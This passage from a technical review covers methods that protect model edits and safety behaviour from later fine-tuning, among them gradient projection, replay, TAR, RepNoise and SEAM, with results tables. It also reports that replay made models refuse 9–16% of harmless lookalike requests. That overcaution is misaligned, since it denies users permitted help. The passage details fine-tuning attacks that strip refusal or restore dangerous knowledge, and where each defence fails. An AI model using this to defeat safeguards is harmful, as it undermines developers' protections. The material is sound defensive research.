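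In the two-weight example, g is (1, −1). With −S as the edit's loss, g_edit is (−2, −1), so the dot product is −1 and g′ is (0.6, −1.2). Replay gives the same gradient at λ = 0.2, so A-GEM amounts to replay with the smallest λ that keeps the score from falling, recalculated at every step. The new loss falls 90% as fast as it would without the projection. However, A-GEM never pushes the score back up, so any damage the projection fails to prevent can accumulate.

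Projection still lets some damage through, because the dot product predicts the change in loss accurately only for small steps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that one projected step of plain gradient descent raises the protected loss by at most ½Cη²‖g′‖², where η is the learning rate, g′ is the projected gradient and C limits how sharply the protected loss can curve. Halving the learning rate cuts this bound to a quarter, although training may then need twice as many steps.

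### An exact projection for one layer

For a single linear layer, the trainer can remove the damage completely, whatever the step size. The layer turns the key k into Wk, and later training adds ΔW to W. The output for k stays the same if ΔWk = 0, which the trainer can ensure by replacing the update with

ΔW′ = ΔW(I − kkᵀ/‖k‖²),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by k gives ΔWk − ΔWk(kᵀk)/‖k‖², which is zero. Each row of the update loses its component along k and keeps the rest.

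If k = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, an update row of (1, 0) would change the layer's output for k by 0.6. The projection turns the row into (0.64, −0.48), which changes the output by 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.

To protect several keys, the trainer removes every direction they span. A layer with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 independent directions, so protecting a large and varied set of prompts can leave little room to learn anything new. Practical methods protect only the directions in which the keys are largest, which makes the guarantee approximate.

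The optimizer can also undo the projection. AdamW rescales each entry separately, so its first step turns (0.64, −0.48) into roughly (1, −1), whose dot product with k is no longer zero. The trainer should therefore project the optimizer's final update instead of the gradient.

The guarantee fails once upstream layers change the key. If training turns k into q = (0.8, 0.6), the projected row changes the output by 0.64 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.224. The original matrix W also produces a different output for q than for k, which no restriction on ΔW can prevent.

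Freezing everything upstream solves this problem, and so does projecting the updates in every layer. If the token vectors are fixed and the first layer's outputs for a protected prompt don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on to the top of the network. Projection in every layer would also stop downstream layers from overriding the edit, which freezing up to the edited layer can't do. But the projection has to cover every trainable matrix, and a new phrasing of the prompt produces different keys that may not have the same protection.

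### AlphaEdit and the same algebra in reverse

AlphaEdit, the editing method in several of the freezing experiments, uses this projection to protect old knowledge from the edit. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, write the old keys as the columns of a matrix K₀ and choose a projection P for which PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit adds ΔP to the weights, where Δ is the change that the edit computes, so

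(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

In the numerical example, k would be the key of an old fact and (0.64, −0.48) a row of the edit.

This does not protect the edit from later training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) suggests that it may even leave the edit exposed, because fine-tuning can write new information into the same unused directions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also reverses the usual aim by using gradient projection to protect a model's general ability from safety training.

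The projection may contribute little to AlphaEdit's results. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that P in Llama 3 8B was almost the identity matrix, since AlphaEdit's default threshold removes only a few dozen directions. Switching the projection off made hardly any difference. The size penalty on the update mattered much more, and edits failed when it was too weak. Making P remove more directions preserved more of the model's unrelated knowledge, but fewer edits worked.

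They then replaced the projection with a penalty that weights each entry of the update by its Fisher information, as EWC does. The average score on CounterFact rose by 1.1 to 2.4 points across three models. This is further evidence that Fisher information helps protect old knowledge during an edit, but they did not test whether the edits survived fine-tuning.

Protecting several kinds of behaviour at once is harder. Liang and colleagues point out that an update has to avoid the protected directions of all of them, which can leave far fewer directions than protecting any one alone. The same would be true of protecting many different edits.

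### Continual-learning methods compared on refusal

Alssum and colleagues compared EWC with methods that protect the network's outputs. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then used LoRA to train it on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 programming exercises.

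Besides EWC, LwF, DER and A-GEM, they tested Refresh Learning and MagMax. Refresh Learning replays old examples and takes a small unlearning step before each learning step. MagMax merges models after training by keeping, for each weight, the larger of the changes made in the two training stages. The methods that store safety examples kept 5% as many as there were examples in the new data.

The first table gives the results, in percentages, after training on harmless data. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by Llama Guard and averaged over three test sets. The task score is the share of correct answers.

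| Method | Maths: attacks | Maths: score | Reviews: attacks | Reviews: score | Code: attacks | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
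| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

EWC's penalty was too weak on maths, where the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. On code, it hindered learning and cut the task score by more than half. The methods that stored safety examples did much better, and A-GEM had the best balance overall.

They then replaced 10% of the new data with harmful requests and compliant answers, and tested only the three most balanced methods, alongside three existing defences. SafeInstr is plain replay. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on new data, with a penalty that limits how far the weights move between turns. SafeLoRA projects the finished LoRA update onto directions taken from the model's earlier safety training.

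| Method | Maths: attacks | Maths: score | Reviews: attacks | Reviews: score | Code: attacks | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 20.1 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 94.7 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 23.0 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 35.5 | 18.3 |
| DER | 2.3 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 94.3 | 1.7 | 19.5 |
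| A-GEM | 16.6 | 20.6 | 15.0 | 94.6 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.3 |

DER still worked well, but A-GEM's attack success rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%. This rise would be expected if small errors accumulate under constant opposition and A-GEM cannot reverse them. DER also beat plain replay on all three tasks, though only slightly on film reviews.

LwF's results with 10% harmful data are hard to believe. Its attack success rates on all three tasks, and two of its three task scores, are identical to the decimal to those with harmless data. When the harmful share of the maths data rose to 20%, LwF's attack success rate jumped to 55.6%. The 10% results may be a copying error, in which case LwF could have begun to fail at a share below 20%. DER's attack success rate was only 3.5% at a 20% share and 4.8% at 30%.

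Replay also made the model too cautious. DER's models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with about 1% after ordinary training. DER had stored only harmful requests with refusals, so adding some harmless lookalikes might have helped. Someone replaying the Space Needle edit would likewise want to include questions about other Seattle landmarks, so that the model doesn't start placing those in Paris too.

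Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since cutting the number of stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate with DER on the poisoned maths data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also lowered the rate in two other models trained on maths, to 7.1% from 83.7% with ordinary training in Mistral 7B, and to 4.0% from 78.8% in Gemma 2B.

### A projection recalculated at every step

Zhang and colleagues report a much stronger result for gradient projection, using a method they call safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each step, they compute the gradient on a single stored refusal, the answer to "How can I bypass safety checks?" If it conflicts with the gradient on the new data, they break it down into its main directions, matrix by matrix. They keep roughly the ten strongest as the columns of a matrix U and replace the new gradient G with

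G − UUᵀG.

This removes several directions from each matrix, where A-GEM removes one direction from the whole gradient.

They trained three models for five epochs on 100 harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 |

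SPF cost almost nothing on useful tasks. Llama scored 84.7% on maths problems after SPF and 84.9% after ordinary training.

Freezing failed against 100 harmful examples in Lee and colleagues' experiments because the damage moved to other layers. SPF may do better because it works in every layer and recalculates the directions at every step, so it can follow the behaviour as the network changes. But like freezing, it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the training. Zhang and colleagues assume that a company runs the training and that the attacker can only upload data.

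SPF can also make a model safer than it was before training. When Mistral was trained on maths problems with SPF, its attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. SPF blocks updates that conflict with refusal but allows those that strengthen it, so refusal can keep getting stronger during training. That could make the model refuse harmless requests more often, as happened with DER.

The theory behind SPF is less solid than the results. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which can undo part of a projection. The proof also assumes that the gradient from one refusal captures everything that matters for safety. In support of this assumption, Zhang and colleagues found that the main directions from one example overlapped by more than 80% with those from a full batch.

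### Constraining weights and activations together

If upstream changes can defeat a projection, an obvious remedy is to hold the activations in place as well. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation for how the output of a layer changes:

change in output ≈ W·Δh + ΔW·h,

leaving aside the layer's non-linear function. Here h is the layer's original input and Δh is the change in that input. Restricting the weights can remove the second term but not the first. Holding the activations steady on a set of test prompts removes the first term for those prompts, but the weights can still change in ways that affect other prompts.

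Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC) constrains both weights and activations. For the weights, it collects the inputs to each feed-forward module's output matrix while the original model refuses harmful requests, then allows updates only along directions in which those inputs are close to zero. This is the single-layer projection with many keys.

One way to hold activations in place uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. During fine-tuning, the model processes harmful requests, and a penalty applies to the squared change in the features tied to refusal.

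They trained four models on film reviews, news articles and maths problems. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The second results column is for Li and colleagues' method of freezing the safety layers, and the third is for AsFT, which, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), keeps each update in line with a direction associated with safety.

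| Model | Ordinary training | Frozen safety layers | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5 | 24.5 | 18.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 36.8 | 33.7 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2 | 19.7 | 29.5 | 10.1 |

Average task accuracy with CWAC was within about one point of ordinary training. Each constraint worked fairly well alone, but the combination was safer on all four models, which supports the argument for using both. However, the activation penalty also uses harmful requests in every training step, so part of its benefit may come from replay.

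CWAC was less reliable in harsher tests. When Llama 2 was trained on film reviews, the unsafe rate with CWAC was 10.5% when 5% of the data was harmful and 30.8% when half was. With ordinary training, the rates were 72.7% and 82.0%. At a learning rate of 0.0001, CWAC's unsafe rate reached about 68%.

Holding the activations steady also doesn't guarantee that later layers will keep responding to them. One way to check is to re-estimate the directions that produce refusal once fine-tuning is done and compare them with the original ones, as *RefusalGuard* (2026) does.

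### Freezing in rotated coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, combine projection with freezing. They argue that safety is hard to protect by freezing individual weights because it is spread across many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rotates each weight matrix into new coordinates:

W̃ = WU.

The columns of U are the main directions of the layer's inputs on harmful requests paired with refusals. The method then freezes the 10% of entries in W̃ with the largest gradients on these examples and trains the rest.

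Freezing a rotated entry is a kind of projection. In the numerical example, if the first new direction is k = (0.6, 0.8) and the second is (0.8, −0.6), the update row (1, 0) has coordinates (0.6, 0.8) along them. Freezing the first coordinate leaves 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.64, −0.48), the same row as before. WSR-Tune chooses which entries to freeze separately for each row of the matrix, so different rows can protect different directions.

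They tested it on harmless data and measured attack success with direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal). The table shows average attack success rate and accuracy on maths problems, both in percent. The Llama 3.1 model was tested on a harder set of problems.

| Model | Attacks, ordinary | Attacks, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
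| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.0 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

It is less clear how much of this comes from the rotation. In the smaller Llama 2 model, freezing important weights without rotating them cut the attack success rate to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. Kim and colleagues also added a second rotation, on the output side of each matrix, which carries no information about safety. This raised the attack success rate from 6.9% to between 8.2% and 8.4%, removing more than half of the advantage over unrotated freezing. The rotation seemed to help more in another version of Llama 2 7B that had received separate safety training. Attacks on that model succeeded 14.7% of the time with 10% of the rotated entries frozen, and 18.4% of the time with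 half of the ordinary weights frozen.

The maths scores are another reason to question the CWAC results. Peng and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.8% for the Llama 2 7B chat model after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a standard set of maths problems. Kim and colleagues got 41.2% for the same model and benchmark. The gap is very large, though differences in training and testing might account for some of it.

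### Whether safety has directions of its own

Some of these defences rely on finding directions that matter for safety but little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find any. They subtracted each model's pretrained weights from its safety-trained weights and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace".

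In their first experiment, they trained the models on either maths problems or harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. The subspace held about the same share of each update. Updates within it affected harmfulness more than updates along random directions did, but they also affected maths ability more.

They then trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and tried to filter out the harm. Without the filter, training raised Qwen2.5 3B's maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. With a filter that kept half of the candidate directions, accuracy was 65% and the harmfulness score was 1.69. The filter therefore removed a little over half of the added harm, but also two thirds of the gain in maths.

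The other two experiments measured overlap directly. If safety had its own directions, safety training and harmful training should both move the weights along them, in opposite ways. But the harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts also didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths prompts.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defences based on such subspaces face fundamental limits. SafeLoRA's poor results on poisoned data fit this well, since it projects a finished update onto a fixed subspace from safety training. SPF is harder to reconcile with their conclusion, but it removes directions during training and updates those directions as the network changes, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues filtered whole updates after training.

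Peng and colleagues accept the finding and use it to argue for their second constraint. They reason that if safety has no separate place in the weights, restricting the weights can't be enough. Kim and colleagues respond to the finding by arguing that rotating the coordinates can make protection more selective. On examples they hadn't used to build the method, the frozen entries covered 53% of the activity on safety examples and 36% on maths problems, compared with 32% and 29% without the rotation.

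That is some separation, but still a lot of overlap. The change of coordinates doesn't fully answer the objection either, because a subspace is the same set of directions in any coordinates, and Ponkshe and colleagues hadn't limited their search to individual weights. WSR-Tune takes its directions from a different source, the inputs to each layer, and can protect different directions in each row.

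Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that safety gradients are at least concentrated in a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. This may be partly because refusals are short and resemble one another. Other tasks can still use the same few directions. They also found that the gradients for maths and code often conflict with the safety gradient, which could not happen if they had no directions in common.

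The algebra of projection in a single layer works even when the new task also uses the protected directions, but the task may then perform worse. With SPF, the loss was only a few tenths of a point on maths and code, though both tasks are far removed from refusal. A task that depends on the same directions as the protected behaviour would probably lose more.

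## Training the edit to withstand later fine-tuning

Replay, weight penalties and gradient projection all need the later trainer's cooperation, which a developer who publishes a model's weights can't count on. Some researchers therefore try to build the protection into the weights before release, so that a safeguard is hard to remove with later training, a property they call tamper resistance. Nearly all of their experiments try to preserve refusal or the absence of dangerous knowledge, and only a few apply the same ideas to other behaviour.

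### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated attackers. They used it mainly to keep Llama 3 8B from answering expert questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The procedure has five steps:

1. Install the safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, they trained the model so that its internal vectors on text about the subject pointed in fixed random directions.
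2. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
3. At several points along this run, measure on separate examples how well the safeguard is holding.
4. Use the gradients of those measurements to update the starting weights, together with the gradient of a second loss that preserves general ability.
5. Discard the copy and repeat from the new starting weights.

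The second loss combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's internal vectors on that text and those of the model from step 1.

The choice of measurement in step 3 mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, than by maximising the attacker's own loss. When they maximised the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps of each simulated attack and then quickly came down again. By the end of training with entropy, the simulated attackers made little progress at any point in their 64 steps. For refusal, the researchers used a loss that falls when the attacked model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

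### One update in detail

Suppose the simulated attack is a single step with learning rate α:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_attack(θ).

Let L_safe be low when the safeguard works. The defender wants L_safe(θ′) to be low but can only choose θ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is

(I − α∇²L_attack(θ)) ∇L_safe(θ′).

The matrix ∇²L_attack, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. It appears because changing θ has two effects on θ′: it moves the point where the attack starts, and it changes the gradient that the attacker follows from there. With the second loss included, the full update is

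θ ← θ − η[λ_safe(I − α∇²L_attack(θ))∇L_safe(θ′) + λ_general∇L_general(θ)].

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. Software can multiply a vector by the Hessian without writing the matrix out, but a 64-step attack produces 64 of these factors. Multiplying by all of them requires storing or recomputing every intermediate version of the model. TAR therefore replaces each factor with the identity matrix I. It computes the gradient of L_safe at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights.

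The two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x shows how this shortcut can change which weight appears to matter more. The edit has set w₁ to 0.5, w₂ is 1, and the attacker wants to restore the output at x = 1 to 1. If the attacker's loss is half the squared error and α = 0.5, one attack step moves the weights to 0.75 and 1.125, which raises the output from 0.5 to 0.84. If L_safe is half the squared distance from 0.5, its gradient at the attacked weights is (0.39, 0.26), so w₁ appears to matter more. The omitted factor multiplies the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 0.875, so the exact gradient is (0.19, 0.23) and w₂ matters slightly more.

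The shortcut still helps in this example. If both weights are 0.71, the network still computes 0.5x, but the same attack step raises the output only to 0.78. When the second loss holds the output at 0.5, the shortcut gradient and the exact gradient both push the weights towards these equal values, though the exact gradient pushes about twice as hard. A longer attack would bring the output back to 1 from either starting point.

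TAR takes a lot of computation even with the shortcut. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 updates to the starting weights, which required 48,000 simulated attack steps. Most of the real attacks in their tests took 500 steps. They saved time by measuring the safeguard at many points along one simulated attack instead of running separate attacks of different lengths. Training an 8-billion-weight model this way took eight 80 GB A100 GPUs.

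### What TAR achieved in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each protected model in 24 or 26 ways, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate and other settings. The table gives their results as the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous questions, original model | After TAR | After TAR and attacks | General questions, original model | General questions, after TAR |
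|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

By comparison, attacks on a model protected by RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, raised its biology score back to 64.9%. TAR was a big improvement at the time, but it lowered general ability by 7 to 13 points.

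TAR did much less to protect refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the protected model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary chat model. Before any attack, jailbreaks succeeded more often against the protected model (31.4%) than the ordinary one (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Tamirisa and colleagues later found a bug that had caused their test attacks to use data in the same orders as in training. With the bug fixed, the protection still held for 500 steps, but whether it held at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data. Other researchers' tests have since found further weaknesses.

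Some of the apparent protection also came from damage to the model. When an attack failed to recover the dangerous knowledge, the attacked model usually did badly on general questions too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see preserving general ability as the attacker's problem. But they acknowledge that an honest user whose data happens to include some of the forbidden material could also end up with a poor model.

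The model with the biology safeguard could still learn from clean data. Training on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on dangerous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, this training was gentler than most of the attacks, with a learning rate at most a tenth of theirs.

TAR also depends on which attackers the developer simulates. An early version failed against attackers who switched between ordinary and dangerous text partway through training, scoring 58.7% on the biology questions afterwards. Adding these attackers to the simulations reduced the score to 29.7%. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that training against a more diverse set of attacks might make the protection generalise better, though a developer can never simulate every attack.

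### Shorter and longer rehearsals

Two other methods from 2024 need much less computing than TAR. *Vaccine* (2024) doesn't simulate an attack at all. At each step of safety training, it finds the small shift δ in the network's internal vectors that most weakens refusal, and trains the model to refuse despite it:

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_refusal(θ, δ).

In tests on mixtures of useful and harmful data, EWC kept the model equally safe at every proportion of harmful data, but in every setting the model learned the new task less well than with Vaccine.

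*Booster* (2024) simulates one harmful training step, from θ to θ′, and penalises the progress that the attacker makes:

L_safety(θ) + λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)].

After fine-tuning on 500 examples, the share of harmful answers was 27.7% with Vaccine, 12.2% with Booster and 6.0% with both. With 2,500 examples, the figures were 75.7%, 71.8% and 68.7%, so most of the benefit had disappeared. Accuracy on the new task averaged 93% to 94% for all three, so learning was hardly affected. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Vaccine and Booster in another way.

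We would expect this loss of protection if a short rehearsal prepares a model only for a short attack. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences and concluded that each protects against a limited kind of attack, such as a small shift or a few training steps. They ran 72 longer attacks on six of these defences, and every attack left the model more harmful than it had been at release.

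PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), makes longer rehearsals affordable. It simulates one long attack and records the total displacement δ of the weights. It then reuses this displacement for k steps of safety training with the loss

aL_safety(θ + δ) + (1 − a)L_safety(θ),

where a sets the balance between safety after the attack and safety at release. Treating δ as fixed is the same shortcut that TAR takes, because the gradient of L_safety(θ + δ) no longer includes the Hessian. TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update, whereas PATCHER spreads the cost of one attack over many.

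The theory behind PATCHER bounds the relative error in the defender's gradient by roughly

η[M_attack·T_test + M_safety·G(T_test − T_train)].

T_train and T_test are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks, the two Ms bound how sharply the losses can curve, and G bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. A longer simulated attack reduces the second term, but the first remains even when the two attacks are equally long. Reusing δ adds an error proportional to η², which is small for small steps. The analysis guarantees that training moves in roughly the right direction, but not that the model will withstand a given attack.

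The experiments used full fine-tuning, which many earlier defences had not been tested against. After attacks with one harmful dataset, a Qwen2.5 1.5B model with ordinary safety training complied with 56.0% of harmful requests on a standard test, while one trained with PATCHER complied with 18.2%. PATCHER's advantage nearly disappeared with a different attack dataset, Toxic-DPO, where the rates were 76.1% and 71.4%. Vaccine, Booster and TAR did no better than ordinary safety training in most of these comparisons.

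### Removing what relearning would use

Simulated attacks teach a model to resist particular kinds of training. RepNoise, the method introduced in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), is instead meant to remove the information that harmful training would build on. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), RepNoise and TAR were the only published methods with publicly available models that gave some resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

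The loss has three parts:

L = L_harmless + βL_noise − γL_harmful.

The first part preserves ordinary ability, and the last makes harmful answers less likely by raising the model's loss on them. Used alone, raising this loss tends to change mainly the final layers. Earlier layers still contain the information needed to produce harmful answers, so an attacker only has to repair the end of the network. L_noise addresses this by penalizing, in each layer, the distance between the distribution of internal vectors on harmful text and random Gaussian noise. If the two distributions matched exactly, the vectors would contain no information about the text.

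The next table gives the original results on Llama 2 7B. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score from 0 to 1, and it was 0.05 before the attack for every model in the table. The weaker attack used 1,000 harmful examples, and the stronger one used 10,000 and a higher learning rate.

| Protection before release | After the weaker attack | After the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.73 |
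| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Nearly all of the protection against the stronger attack came from the noise term. Protection also depended on which layers RepNoise could change. The weaker attack raised harmfulness to 0.73 when Rosati and colleagues froze layers 0 to 10 while applying RepNoise, but only to 0.10 when they froze layers 20 to 31.

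The protected model still learned harmless tasks. On five text-generation datasets, its scores after training were within 0.01 of the original model's. But after training on one of these datasets, the weaker attack raised harmfulness to 0.27, so ordinary fine-tuning may weaken the protection. RepNoise also worked against kinds of harm left out of its training, but only when the examples came from the same dataset. It failed against a different collection of harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and more data could defeat it.

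Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. One of their examples is a two-weight network, f(x) = abx, where x is either 1 or −1 and the forbidden task is to output x. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about x. But the slope of the squared-error loss is −1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and leaves b at 1, and the network then does the task perfectly.

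If a and b are both 0, the output is the same but both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes either value. Even this is weak protection, because an attacker can set b to 1 by hand without changing the output and then train as before. Protection depends on how quickly training can rebuild the ability, which a test of the released model's knowledge can't measure. Removing information may still slow relearning in practice, as it seems to have done in the RepNoise experiments.

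### Making the attack damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accept that an attacker will be able to train the model and try to make the result useless. Their method, SEAM, compares two gradients: g_harm, from harmful questions with harmful answers, and g_useful, from ordinary instructions. The loss is

L = L_unlearn + βL_refusal + γ·cos(g_harm, g_useful).

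Minimising the cosine between the gradients for harmful training and useful tasks makes their dot product negative, so each step of harmful training raises the loss on useful tasks. L_unlearn raises the loss on harmful answers so that the attacker needs more steps, each of which further damages performance on useful tasks. L_refusal trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

Differentiating the cosine requires the Hessian again. SEAM can't simply drop it as TAR does, because the weights affect the cosine only through the two gradients, and nothing would be left. Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian's product with a direction v by computing a gradient twice, at slightly different weights:

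∇²L·v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)]/ε.

They set ε to 0.001 because much smaller or larger values made the estimate too inaccurate. Training took about three times as long with the cosine term as without it.

On Llama 2 7B, SEAM slightly lowered the average score on general tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning, the protected model did about as well as the original at classifying film reviews (94.4% against 94.0%) and solving maths problems (17.3% against 18.8%).

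To test how well the protection generalised, they trained it on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the others. The table gives harmfulness and general ability after these attacks, as percentages.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, original | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
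| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

Strong attacks made the model unusable, as intended, but the weakest attack narrowly succeeded by Wang and colleagues' criterion. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%.

An attacker might also avoid the trap by training on useful examples alongside the harmful ones. Suppose g_harm is (1, 0), g_useful is (−0.6, 0.8), and the step size is 0.01. A step against g_harm alone raises the useful loss by 0.006, while a step against their sum, (0.4, 0.8), lowers both losses by 0.004. For gradients of equal size, some step lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack that included a useful task, but they leave attacks designed to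 preserve the model's abilities to future work.

Fine-tuning on a mix of harmful and ordinary data doesn't necessarily destroy a model protected with SEAM, which benefits honest users. When 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6% in the original model but only 9.5% with SEAM, and the SEAM model's general ability stayed at 50.8%.

Other methods also aim to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. According to Zloczower and colleagues, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that teaching it to answer them properly also damages its general ability.

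### Using these methods on other edits

TAR's procedure doesn't require the safeguard to concern harm. To protect an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a developer could simulate training on sentences that place it in Seattle, then update the starting weights so that the score S stays high after that training. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this with a fact edited by ROME or a similar method. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* calls for research on edits that survive the whole process of developing a model, but doesn't test this kind of training.

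TAR's results on refusal are probably a better guide to how well an edit can be trained to withstand fine-tuning than its results on dangerous knowledge. Removed knowledge only has to stay missing, and an attack that damages the model makes it less likely to return. An edited fact is more like refusal, where TAR achieved little, because the model has to keep producing a particular response.

Model fingerprints come closest to a test on arbitrary facts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B up to 24,576 secret answers to natural-sounding prompts. The answers were sensible, but the original model gave them a low probability, so they resemble false facts more than the strange trigger phrases in other fingerprints do. The fingerprints lasted longer when training simulated later fine-tuning on unrelated data, though this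 took more computing. This is encouraging for ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that an answer would survive training on data that contradicts it.

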